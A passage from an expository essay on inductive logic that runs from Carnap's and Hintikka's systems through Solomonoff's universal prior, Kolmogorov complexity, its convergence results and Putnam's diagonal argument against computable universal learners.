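Huttegger (2016) shows in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* that Carnap's rules result from choosing a Dirichlet distribution for μ, which is a distribution over the chances of finitely many kinds. With equal starting weights, its density is proportional to the product of the chances, each raised to the power λ/k − 1. For two colours and λ = 2, both exponents are 0, so the density is flat and every value of p is equally likely. Ten green stones then have probability ∫p¹⁰dp = 1/11 and eleven have probability 1/12,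 so after ten green stones the probability that the next is green is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, as before. A large λ concentrates the density near p = 1/2, and a λ close to 0 concentrates it near 0 and 1.

The theorem also has a finite version, which Zabell (1989) uses in *The Rule of Succession* to explain what one nineteenth-century historian of probability called a "remarkable" coincidence. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier showed in 1799 that if an urn holds N balls and every possible number of black ones is equally likely, a person who draws from it without replacement should follow Laplace's rule, whatever N is. Any exchangeable prior over N draws is a mixture of urns with known contents, so the probabilities it gives to the numbers of black balls determine it completely. Laplace's flat prior over p also makes every number of black balls in N draws equally likely, so it is the same prior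 up to the Nth draw.

### When one green stone makes the next more likely

The principle of instantial relevance says that observing an individual of some kind raises the probability that the next one is of that kind. It is a precise form of the requirement that a prior be responsive. For endless exchangeable sequences, de Finetti's theorem shows when it holds. The probability that the first stone is green is the average of p under μ, and the probability that the first two are green is the average of p². Therefore

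P(second green | first green) = (average of p²) / (average of p) = (average of p) + (variance of p) / (average of p).

The variance measures how spread out μ is, and it is never negative, so seeing a green stone never makes the next one less likely to be green, and makes it more likely whenever μ has any spread. Under the flat prior, the average is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, so the probability rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. Under m†, μ gives all its probability to p = 1/2, so the variance is 0 and the probability stays at 1/2. Symmetry therefore doesn't guarantee learning, which is one reason Carnap also had to choose a particular measure.

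The guarantee doesn't hold for finite sequences. Neth points out that the counter-inductive grue prior for two emeralds is exchangeable, since GB and BG have the same probability. But this prior can't be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence.

### Laws with probability zero

Laplace's rule makes the next stone very likely to be green after a long run of green, but it does much worse with "all emeralds are green". After ten green stones, the probability that the next m are all green is

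11/12 × 12/13 × … × (10 + m)/(11 + m) = 11/(11 + m),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This is 1/2 for the next 11 stones, about 10% for the next 100 and about 1% for the next 1,000. As m grows it tends to 0, so the law that every stone is green has probability 0. A longer run of evidence only delays the decline. The philosopher C. D. Broad drew attention to this in 1918, and Zabell reports that his contemporaries saw it as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

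Li proves that the same happens for every λ above 0. With two colours, the probability that the next stone breaks a run of n greens is (λ/2)/(n + λ). These probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so an exception is eventually certain. In de Finetti's terms, the law requires p to be exactly 1, and a smooth density gives every single point probability 0. The straight rule avoids this because its prior puts all its weight on uniform sequences.

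Carnap replied that what matters is the "instance confirmation" of a law, the probability that the next individual will conform to it. John Maynard Keynes had likewise read "all As are Bs" as a claim about any given A. This is enough for someone who will see only a few more stones. It doesn't help a scientist who wants to compare "all emeralds are green" with "99.9% of emeralds are green", because the probability of the first hypothesis stays at 0 whatever she observes.

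The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a repair in 1966. He first divides the probability among hypotheses about which kinds exist at all. For two colours there are three of these: all the stones are green, all are blue, or both colours occur. In the simplest version each hypothesis gets 1/3, and Laplace's rule makes the predictions under the third. Ten green stones have probability 1 if all are green, 0 if all are blue, and 1/11 under Laplace's rule, so the probability that every stone is green becomes

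(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 × 1/11) = 11/12.

The next stone is green with probability 143/144. As green stones accumulate, the law's probability tends to 1. A single blue stone would reduce it to 0, and predictions would then follow Laplace's rule. Hintikka's full system has a second parameter, α, which controls the prior probability of such laws. When α is infinite, that probability is 0 and the system reduces to Carnap's continuum.

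The repair has to give up part of what led to Carnap's formula. With three or more kinds, the sufficientness postulate fails because, as Zabell notes, predictions in systems of this type also depend on how many kinds have not yet appeared. With two kinds, the prediction for a kind is no longer a linear function of how often it has been observed. The repair also adds another parameter, α, that logic doesn't determine.

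Li suggests another solution, which is to replace the counts in Carnap's formula with their squares. With λ = 2 and two colours, "all green" then has a prior probability of about 19%. But the rule's predictions no longer converge to the observed frequencies. If 60% of the stones are green, its predictions settle near 69%. The squared rule is also not exchangeable, contrary to Li's claim, since it gives GGB a probability of 1/18 and GBG a probability of 1/12.

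### Patterns and resemblances

Suppose the first ten stones are GBGBGBGBGB. Most people would expect green next. Laplace's rule uses only the counts, so it gives green a probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/2. The probability would still be 1/2 after ten thousand alternating stones. Changing λ does not help, and neither does Hintikka's repair, because the prior remains exchangeable. Order makes no difference to an exchangeable prior, so no pattern in the order can become evidence.

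De Finetti also studied weaker symmetries. One of them, Markov exchangeability, lets each outcome depend on the one before, so predictions use how often each colour has followed green and how often each has followed blue. In the ten alternating stones, four blue stones have a successor, and all four successors are green. Laplace's rule applied to those successors gives green a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6. This rule would not capture a pattern such as GGBBGGBB, in which each colour follows green about half the time. Someone could extend the rule to use the last two stones, but they would first have to suspect that two are enough.

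The sufficientness postulate also has a drawback, which Huttegger describes as the main obstacle to reasoning by analogy. Suppose a wheel of fortune numbered 1 to 12 has stopped at 7 ten times in a row. Laplace's rule gives 7 a probability of 11/22 and every other number 1/22, so 8 is no more likely than 1, although a wheel that favours 7 may well favour its neighbours too. The philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested mixing several Carnapian rules with different starting weights. A stop at 7 can then raise the probability of 8 while exchangeability still holds, but this effect fades as observations accumulate. Making it last requires giving up exchangeability as well.

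### Which predicates?

Carnap's measures also depend on the list of kinds. If a jeweller divides blue stones into light and dark ones, k rises from 2 to 3, and under m* the probability of green after ten green stones falls from 11/12 to 11/13. Carnap at first required a language whose predicates could express every property of the individuals. He later required instead that adding predicates leave existing values unchanged. Unequal starting weights can achieve that here. If λ stays at 2, giving green an initial probability of 1/2 and each shade of blue 1/4 restores 11/12, but someone still has to decide that the two shades together weigh as much as green.

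"Grue" raises the same difficulty more sharply. Requiring exchangeability for green and blue seems to exclude the grue prior once there are three stones. Neth calls a stone grue if it is first and green, or second or third and blue. Giving equal weight to each possible number of grue stones then assigns probability 1/4 to GBB, where all three are grue, but only 1/12 to BBG, where one is. Both sequences have one green stone, so the prior is not exchangeable for green. But it is exchangeable for grue, so anyone who required that instead would accept it and reject Laplace's rule, which is not exchangeable for grue. The uniform prior meets both requirements.

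Neth considers a reply that does not rely on a preference for familiar words. If someone picks the stones at random and their colours do not depend on when she looks at them, green then blue (GB) should be as likely as blue then green (BG). Exchangeability for grue does not require this, and even allows certainty that GB will occur. The reply is reasonable, but it uses information about how the stones reach the observer, which pure logic does not supply. Carnap similarly treated the choice between "green" and "grue" as a question about which language to adopt, and held that a degree of confirmation was always relative to a language.

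### Who chooses λ?

In 1952 Carnap treated the choice of λ as a practical matter. He saw an inductive method as an instrument that a dissatisfied scientist could replace "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". He later preferred to base the choice on general reasons for adopting a whole framework, and considered particular successes an inferior basis. Meanwhile he kept enlarging the set of acceptable priors. His last system allowed unequal starting weights and had further parameters for how wide each attribute is and how similar two attributes are.

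This brought him close to the subjectivists, and his student Richard Jeffrey became a full subjectivist. But Carnap still required credibility, the initial function that evidence then modifies, to be symmetric between individuals. He agreed that credence, a person's actual degrees of belief at some time, could be rational without this symmetry. De Finetti never thought reason required exchangeability. Huttegger explains that de Finetti saw it as a personal judgement that already presupposes some knowledge of the situation. A person who suspects that a machine is alternating the colours has no reason to make that judgement, and she would be inconsistent if she rejected it and still used Laplace's rule.

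Carnap's position differs little from the subjectivist's on λ. Carnap had no argument that would bind everyone to choose 2 over 20, and a subjectivist would not ask for one. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach concluded that a free parameter undermines the claim that these systems are a logic. If experience is to decide which λ is adequate, they argued, the standard for judging that experience needs its own justification. A Bayesian can put a prior over several values of λ and update it on the data, but she still has to choose that prior.

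## What is the universal prior, and what does it learn?

A Bayesian who mixes several values of λ can also add a rule for detecting alternating colours, Hintikka's system, and anything else she finds plausible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff extended this idea by proposing a mixture that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. This mixture is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff-Levin distribution.

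Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that Solomonoff's theory formalises optimal inductive inference. The theory covers only sequence prediction, but they argue that other learning problems can be put in this form. For example, a program that learns to label photographs predicts every second item in the sequence "photograph, label, photograph, label".

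### A small mixture

Write 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one, and consider a mixture of three hypotheses. "All the stones are green" has weight 1/4, "the colours alternate, starting with green" has weight 1/4, and "each colour is the toss of a fair coin" has weight 1/2. If every stone turns out green, the weights and predictions change as follows:

| Green stones so far | "All green" | "Alternating" | "Fair coin" | Probability that the next is green |
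|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 16/17 | 0 | 1/17 | 0.971 |
| 10 | 512/513 | 0 | 1/513 | 0.999 |

The first green stone lowers the probability that the next stone is green from 3/4 to 1/2, because both regular hypotheses predict a green first stone but only one predicts a green second. So even a mixture that learns well is not responsive at every step. The second green stone rules out alternation, and each one after that halves the coin's weight relative to "all green".

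The mixture gives ten green stones a probability of 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/1,024 = 513/2,048, so its total loss is 1.997 bits. "All green" has zero loss on these stones, so the mixture's regret relative to it is also 1.997 bits. The regret stays below 2 bits however many green stones follow, because the mixture always gives the whole sequence a probability above 1/4.

The same reasoning works for any mixture ξ (xi) with weight wᵢ on hypothesis Pᵢ:

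ξ(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x)

This property is domination. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns it into a bound on regret:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ

The mixture therefore loses at most −log₂ wᵢ bits more than hypothesis i on any sequence. This bound is 2 bits for a weight of 1/4 and 10 bits for a weight of 1/1,024. On ten stones that fit neither regular pattern, the small mixture loses 11 bits and the fair coin loses 10, a difference exactly equal to the bound.

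### Coin flips as programs

A machine can produce the same mixture. Suppose it reads fair coin flips as 0s and 1s and prints a sequence. If the first two flips are 00, it prints 1s forever. If they are 01, it prints 1 and 0 in turn. If the first flip is 1, it prints all the later flips unchanged. The output begins with ten 1s if the flips begin with 00, which has probability 1/4, or with eleven 1s, which has probability 1/2,048. The total is again 513/2,048.

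The flips themselves follow the uniform prior, under which nobody learns anything. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that the no-free-lunch theorems also start from a uniform distribution, and that passing this distribution through a machine removes their negative consequences. Many different sequences of flips produce the same regular output, so regular outputs are more probable than irregular ones. The theorems still hold for anyone who considers all outputs equally probable.

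To get the universal prior, one replaces the toy machine with a universal one. The standard choice is a monotone machine, which reads its input once from left to right and cannot erase what it has printed. The first flips select one of all the possible monotone machines, and the universal machine then imitates that machine on the flips that follow. No machine's code is the beginning of another's, so it is always clear where a code ends. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x:

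M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x

A program here is a finite string of flips. It is minimal for x if the machine prints x after reading all of it, but not after reading only part of it.

### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal machine. On the toy machine, the shortest program for ten 1s is two bits long, while an irregular sequence of ten stones needs eleven. A million 1s have a low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of π. Most sequences don't, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ sequences of n stones have a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself.

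Sterkenburg credits Solomonoff with first proposing something like this measure. Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently later in the 1960s. Switching to another universal machine changes every object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large.

The shortest program whose output starts with x contributes 2^(−its length) to M(x), so the universal prior's total loss on x cannot exceed that length. If a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π, the loss on those digits never exceeds 1,000 bits, even after a billion digits. Someone who always predicts the most probable digit will be wrong at most 1,000 times, because each mistake adds at least one bit to the loss.

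### Programs that stop printing

Suppose the flips 00 made the toy machine print two 1s and then run forever without printing anything more. The sequence 11 would have probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, but 110 and 111 would have only 1/16 each. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine prints 11 and then nothing more.

A function that can lose probability in this way is a semi-measure. It satisfies

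ν(empty sequence) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x),

whereas an ordinary probability distribution over endless sequences, or measure, satisfies both with an equals sign. A universal machine can run programs that get stuck, so the universal prior is only a semi-measure. Nobody can simply remove those programs, because no procedure can identify them all.

The universal prior is also semi-computable. To approximate M(x), a computer runs more and more programs for more and more steps and adds 2^(−length) whenever a minimal program prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but the user can't tell at any stage how much remains to be added. No program can calculate M(x) to a guaranteed accuracy.

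### Solomonoff's definition and Levin's

Solomonoff's 1964 paper describes several models of prediction. One is a mixture over all computable measures, and others use random input to a universal machine. Sterkenburg notes that the presentation was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework in a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation.

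One difficulty was that no program can list exactly the computable measures, since it would have to know which machines go on printing. Levin therefore widened the class to all semi-computable semi-measures. A program can list these by listing the monotone machines, including those that get stuck, because each machine's output distribution is a semi-computable semi-measure and every semi-computable semi-measure arises in this way (setting aside a technicality about the empty sequence). This leads to the second definition of the universal prior:

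ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

The list ν₁, ν₂, … contains every semi-computable semi-measure. The weights are all positive and sum to at most 1, and a program can approximate them from below. The mixture is therefore also a semi-computable semi-measure. So, unlike the class of computable measures, this class contains members that dominate the whole class.

Mathematicians had known for decades that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the definitions give exactly the same class of priors, again apart from the value for the empty sequence. To turn a universal machine into a mixture, one groups its programs by the machine they imitate. If the code for a machine is five bits long, that machine's output distribution has weight 1/32. To turn a mixture into a universal machine, one assigns each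 machine codes whose total probability matches its weight. A weight of 3/8, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8, so the corresponding machine gets a two-bit code and a three-bit code.

A semi-measure can dominate every other in Levin's class without being a universal prior. In Wood and colleagues' counterexample, the first stone is green or blue with probability 1/2 each, and every longer sequence has half the probability that a universal prior gives it. This semi-measure is dominant, but it loses no probability at the first step. A universal prior loses some at every step, because for any program that prints x there is another that prints x and then stops. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra properties of universal priors have any benefit, since the convergence proofs use only domination.

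### What the universal prior learns

A source is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy, even if the sequences it produces are not computable. For example, a fair coin is a very simple computable source, but with probability 1 no program can print the infinite sequence of its tosses.

Let μ (mu) be a computable source and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. If a mixture gives each hypothesis ν (nu) a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), its regret relative to μ is at most K(μ) bits on every sequence. The same bound holds for the universal prior M, up to an additive constant. Every computable predictor that never gives an outcome probability 0 corresponds to such a source, so M is optimal relative to all of these predictors.

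It is also reliable for all computable sources. With probability 1 under μ,

M(next outcome | past outcomes) − μ(next outcome | past outcomes) → 0.

Sterkenburg derives this kind of convergence, for mixtures of ordinary measures, from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. Suppose Ann gives positive probability to every event to which Bob does. Bob must then be certain that Ann's predictions will converge to his as they watch the same outcomes. Ann meets this condition if she uses a mixture with positive weight w on Bob's measure μ, because an event with probability 0.01 under μ has probability at least 0.01 × w under the mixture. If the data come from μ, Bob's certainty is justified. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

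Solomonoff proved a stronger result in 1978. For sequences of 0s and 1s, Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states it as

Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μ(0 | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))²] ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant,

where E is the average over sequences drawn from μ and the sum runs over all future steps.

The bound follows from domination in two steps. First, the regret relative to μ, averaged over the sequences that μ produces, is at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant, in natural logarithms. This average is a sum of one term per prediction. Second, a standard inequality shows that each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities, so dividing by two gives the bound. Infinitely many squares can have a finite sum only if they tend to 0, so this is a second proof of convergence.

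In the small mixture, if the stones are all green, the squared errors are 1/16, 1/4, 1/36, 1/100 and so on. They add up to about 0.35, which is below the bound of ½ × ln 4, or 0.69, for a weight of 1/4. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of predictions that are wrong by more than 0.1 is therefore at most 34,700 over the infinite future.

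That number is finite, but the bound doesn't specify when the errors will occur. It can also be very pessimistic. Hutter's 2007 paper considers a sequence that repeats one picture forever. If the picture has a complexity of a million bits, the total bound allows for about a million errors. But most of the information about this source is in the first picture. A second bound, on future errors, shows that only a few more should occur once the predictor has seen that picture.

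### How it differs from Carnap's measures

Because Laplace's rule ignores order, its total loss on a thousand alternating stones is about 1,005 bits. The universal prior loses at most the length of a short program that prints alternating 1s and 0s, and that length does not grow with the number of stones. A short program can also print the pattern GGBBGGBB, which the Markov version of Laplace's rule could not learn to predict. No one has to guess the kind of pattern in advance, as long as a program can produce it.

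When order doesn't matter, this flexibility worsens the universal prior's predictions by only a limited amount. Laplace's rule is computable, so the universal prior's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed number of bits. The same is true of every rule in Carnap's continuum with a positive computable λ.

The second difference is that Laplace's rule always gives universal laws probability 0. Hutter shows that restricting such a law to a finite population helps very little. If there are N ravens and the first n are all black, Laplace's rule gives the law that all N are black a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is about 0.1% after a million ravens out of a billion. He considers this contrary to scientific practice, where people believe such laws after examining a tiny fraction of the cases.

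He also considers a repair much like Hintikka's, which gives the law a positive prior of its own. A fair coin and a fair die seem to need positive priors too, and continuing in this way leads to a positive prior for every chance that a program can compute.

Under the universal prior, the probability of n green stones falls as n grows, but it can't fall below the contribution of the program that prints 1s forever, so it approaches a positive limit. The probability of any further run of green stones, given the first n, is a ratio of two numbers that both approach this limit, so it tends to 1. The law that all the stones are green, which Carnap's measures could never confirm, therefore becomes practically certain.

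Under the universal prior, the probability of a blue stone falls unevenly. After n green stones it is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. For most n this is at most about 1/n, as with Laplace's rule, but it is much higher when n has a short description. In the case of sunrises, the probability that the sun fails to rise is higher after 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 days than after a typical number of days of that size. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but replies that special dates sometimes do matter, as when programmers expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000. His better argument is that these probabilities have a finite sum, so they cannot be high too often. Under Laplace's rule, the corresponding sum is infinite.

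Finally, Carnap's predictions changed when the jeweller divided blue stones into light and dark ones. Hutter proves that the universal prior's weights stay the same, up to a constant factor, under any regrouping that a short program can carry out, such as merging two shades of blue or translating between "green" and "grue". For a computable source, the factor makes no difference in the long run, but two universal priors may disagree completely about the first ten stones. Early predictions therefore depend on the choice of universal machine, much as Carnap's depended on the choice of language.

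### Sources that no program can compute

Suppose a mine's proportion of green stones is a number that no program can calculate. This source is not in the mixture, so the convergence theorem does not apply to it. But Laplace's rule learns any proportion, computable or not, and the universal prior's total loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed amount. The universal prior's average regret relative to the true source therefore also tends to zero. Hutter makes the general point that if any computable predictor's average regret tends to zero on some source, the universal prior's does too.

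The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder case in the post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. He argued that a Bayesian machine with a universal prior could never realise that the prior was wrong. A commenter on the post imagined a black box that correctly answers whether any program will halt. No program can do this, so the hypothesis that the box can has no weight in the mixture. A person who saw the box succeed repeatedly would soon believe that it could.

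Another commenter replied that if a computer could simulate the person, the person's way of predicting is already in the mixture. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had given a similar answer when Dai (2009) asked, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, how to handle uncertainty without a universal distribution. Yudkowsky wrote that Solomonoff's distribution is "trying to beat any computable probability distribution" over the universe and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. This argument relies on optimality where reliability is not available. Sterkenburg compares it to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which guaranteed success only where some method could succeed.

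The reply is stronger than it may look, because the universal prior can predict the box's answers well even though it gives no weight to the hypothesis that explains them. Suppose the data are the box's answers on whether programs 1, 2, 3 and so on halt. No program prints the whole sequence, but a short one can print the first million answers if it includes the number of those million programs that halt. It runs them all side by side until that many have halted, at which point the remaining programs are the ones that never halt. The two numbers, a million and the count, take about 20 bits each. The universal prior's total loss on the million answers is therefore roughly 40 bits plus a fixed overhead, so it gives nearly all of them very high probability.

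Dai's objection still stands as a claim about belief. A prior that leaves out the true hypothesis doesn't help someone who wants to know what the box is, rather than just predict its next answer.

The uniform prior never learns, even though it avoids probabilities of 0 and 1. It is a counterexample to a third position in the same discussion, that the prior hardly matters because evidence soon overwhelms any prior that avoids those probabilities.

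### Exceptions among random sequences

The convergence theorem holds with probability 1, which leaves room for exceptions. One might hope that these are all freak sequences, such as a fair coin that lands heads for ever. The mathematician Per Martin-Löf gave a precise account of what it means for a sequence not to be a freak. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source μ if it passes every test for randomness that a program could carry out. Levin showed that this is equivalent to a condition on the universal prior:

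M(x₁ … xₙ) ≤ c × μ(x₁ … xₙ) for some constant c and every n.

A sequence can be defined as random if the universal prior M never does better on it than the true source by more than a fixed number of bits. We might therefore expect M's predictions to converge on every random sequence.

In 2003 Hutter reported that the published proof of this was incomplete, and showed that domination alone is not enough to prove it. His argument uses mixtures of coins, for example one with a 1/4 chance of heads and one with a 1/2 chance. For some sequences, the probabilities under the two coins always stay within a fixed factor of each other. If the test for randomness uses this mixture in place of M, such a sequence is random for both coins, but the mixture's predictions cannot converge to both 1/4 and 1/2.

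Hutter and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik partly settled the question in 2004. They constructed universal priors that fail to converge on at least one Martin-Löf random sequence, which shows that not every universal prior learns from every typical sequence. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because the sequences on which such a prior fails have total probability 0 under the source. They also found a predictor that converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but it is not a universal prior.

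### When only some outcomes are predictable

A sequence that alternates photographs and labels may have a simple rule for the labels but none for the order of the photographs. Solomonoff's theorem requires a computable source for the entire sequence, so it doesn't guarantee that the universal prior will learn the labels.

In some sequences of 0s and 1s, every second outcome repeats the one before. The theorem applies to such a sequence if fair coin tosses determine the other outcomes, because the whole source is then computable, but not if the other outcomes follow no computable source. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that in the second case the universal prior can fail to learn even this rule. They also showed that a normalised version learns it, along with any other computable pattern in selected outcomes. Normalising means dividing the probabilities of 0 and 1 by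 their sum at each step, so that they add up to 1. The original prior therefore fails because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. It comes to give the wrong outcome a very small probability compared with the right one, but it keeps giving a substantial probability to the possibility that nothing comes next.

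## Can a computer use the universal prior?

The universal prior learns every computable pattern, but no program can calculate it. In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that explains why nobody can have both. His target was Carnap's inductive logic, which he interpreted as a design for a learning machine. He made two demands of it:

- It must eventually detect every computable pattern. If the stones follow such a pattern, the method must at some point begin to give each next stone a probability above 1/2, and go on doing so.
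- It must be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* recounts the dispute that followed. One of Putnam's examples was a pattern in which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam argued that scientists could discover this pattern, so a reconstruction of their methods should be able to discover it too. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. That restriction avoids Putnam's argument, because a program can list all the exact laws of finite span and mix them, but the resulting method can never learn the prime-number pattern.

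### A sequence that each program fails to learn

Suppose that a predictor p is computable. Putnam's argument uses p to construct a sequence of stones, one at a time:

xₜ₊₁ = green if p(green | x₁ … xₜ) ≤ 1/2, and blue otherwise

Each stone in the sequence has a colour to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate the sequence by running p, so the sequence is computable. This means p isn't reliable for all computable sources, so it doesn't meet the first demand. It also isn't optimal among computable predictors, because it loses at least one bit on every stone, while a computable predictor that gives this sequence probability 1 loses nothing.

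For Laplace's rule, the construction produces a familiar sequence in which the colours alternate for ever. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first stone is green. The probability of green is then 2/3, so the second stone is blue, which brings the probability back to 1/2. A designer could respond by giving half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to "the colours alternate, starting with green". This mixture gives green a probability of 3/4 at the start, so its sequence begins with blue. That stone refutes the added hypothesis, and Laplace's rule makes all the remaining predictions. The sequence continues with one green stone and then alternates, starting with green. Every further repair produces another computable predictor, and the construction produces a sequence for that predictor too.

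A program may be able to calculate p's probabilities only approximately, and if one of them is exactly 1/2, no approximation will ever show that it isn't slightly higher. The program can instead calculate each probability to within 0.05 and choose green if the result is at most 1/2. p then gives no stone a probability above 0.55, so it still fails.

### Hypotheses from outside

Putnam believed that another method could meet both demands. The hypothetico-deductive method keeps a list of hypotheses in the order people propose them, and predicts with the first one that fits all the data so far. If someone proposes the true pattern, the method will eventually settle on it, because each false hypothesis ahead of it will sooner or later make a wrong prediction.

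A computer can carry out the method, but it has to be given the hypotheses. No program can produce a list of complete sequences that includes every computable one. If one could, another program could use the list to build a sequence whose first stone differs from the first stone of the first sequence, whose second stone differs from the second stone of the second sequence, and so on. This new sequence would be computable but would not be on the list.

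In 1994 the philosopher Kevin Kelly and two colleagues asked why Carnap's methods should not receive the same outside help. A Bayesian who is given the hypotheses can mix them, and her predictions will also converge on the true pattern. Sterkenburg concludes that the two approaches are in the same position, so Putnam's argument gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The argument still applies to any method that predicts from past observations alone.

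### Approximation from below

Levin's class of semi-computable semi-measures seems to offer a way out, similar to an older one for computable functions. Suppose a program lists functions f₁, f₂, … that each have a value for every whole number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is computable but differs from every function on the list. If the list may include programs that never halt, fₙ(n) can lack a value. In that case g(n) lacks one too, and there is no contradiction. This is why a universal machine can exist. Similarly, once the class includes machines that stop printing, some of its members dominate all the others. These are the universal priors. M(x) is not computable, but a program can approximate it from below.

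The universal prior escapes Putnam's argument only because it loses some probability. If it lost none, the probabilities of all sequences of a given length would sum to 1, and a user could approximate them all from below until the estimates summed to, say, 0.999. No estimate could then be more than 0.001 too low, so the prior would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply to it.

A predictor, however, needs conditional probabilities, and each of these is a ratio:

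M(green | x) = M(x followed by green) / M(x)

A program can approximate both numbers from below, but the ratio of its estimates can rise or fall. If the estimates are 0.02 and 0.04, the ratio is 0.5. If the numerator rises to 0.03, the ratio rises to 0.75, and if the denominator then rises to 0.06, the ratio falls back to 0.5.

There might still be some cleverer way to approximate the predictions from below. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that there is none. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof, which goes back to Putnam's original construction. Suppose that some program could produce rising estimates of the probability that the next stone is green, and that these approached the true value without ever exceeding it. Another program could then do the following:

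1. Estimate the probability of green after no stones, after one green stone, after two, and so on, working on all these cases side by side until one estimate exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the universal prior learns the sequence in which every stone is green. Let n₀ be the number of green stones in that case.
2. Print n₀ green stones and then a blue one.
3. Repeat the search for sequences that continue with green stones only. Such a continuation is also computable, so the search ends again, after n₁ more green stones. Print those and another blue stone.
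4. Continue in this way for ever.

The printed sequence is computable, so the universal prior should learn it, with a total loss no greater than the length of a program that prints it. But the prior gives green a probability above 1/2 just before each blue stone, so its predictions do not converge. Each blue stone also adds more than one bit to the total loss, which therefore grows without limit. These contradictions show that the supposed program for computing the prior cannot exist.

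### Weaker kinds of computability

The predictions are still limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. The guesses can go up and down on the way, and the user can't tell how close the latest one is.

If every limit-computable predictor counts as a possible method, Putnam's argument again shows that none of them is optimal. A computer with the black box from the previous section, which determines whether any program halts, could calculate limit-computable predictions to any accuracy. It could therefore construct a sequence that a given limit-computable predictor never learns. That sequence is itself limit-computable, so some other limit-computable predictor predicts every stone correctly. A stronger box, which also determines whether programs that use the first box halt, leads to the same result one level higher, and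 Sterkenburg notes that this continues through the whole hierarchy.

A computer with the box could construct a sequence of this kind against the universal prior too. The prior predicts the box's own answers very well, but it would lose at least 0.86 bits per stone on this sequence forever.

### Does it succeed whenever any method can?

Reichenbach hoped to show that induction works if any method does. A defender of the universal prior can argue that its optimality is a guarantee of this kind, because the prediction methods people can devise are presumably computable, even if nature is not.

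This guarantee is weaker than Reichenbach's slogan suggests, because it doesn't ensure that the universal prior converges on every sequence on which some other predictor does. Sterkenburg points out that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

A more serious difficulty is that the universal prior is not one of the computable methods it is compared with. Its guarantee does not help someone who has to choose a computable method, because Putnam's argument shows that no computable method has it. Allowing any method that a program can approximate does not help either. Anyone who uses such an approximation has to stop calculating at some point and make a prediction. If a program can decide when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies. If no program can, the person is relying on an ability that computers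 lack, so a computer cannot carry out the procedure.

Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer the universal prior to an ordinary mixture of all computable measures if its defender drops the comparison with other methods and claims only that the prior is reliable for every computable source. The mixture is also reliable for these sources, and it assumes only that the source is computable. Like the universal prior, it is incomputable, but it loses no probability. The bound on the universal prior's loss doesn't provide a usable method, but it is still a correct theorem and can serve as a benchmark for computable predictors.

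### What computable learners can do

Putnam's argument leaves open how much a computable learner can achieve. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* begins with programs that predict the next colour without giving a probability. Such a program may run forever without answering, which counts as a mistake.

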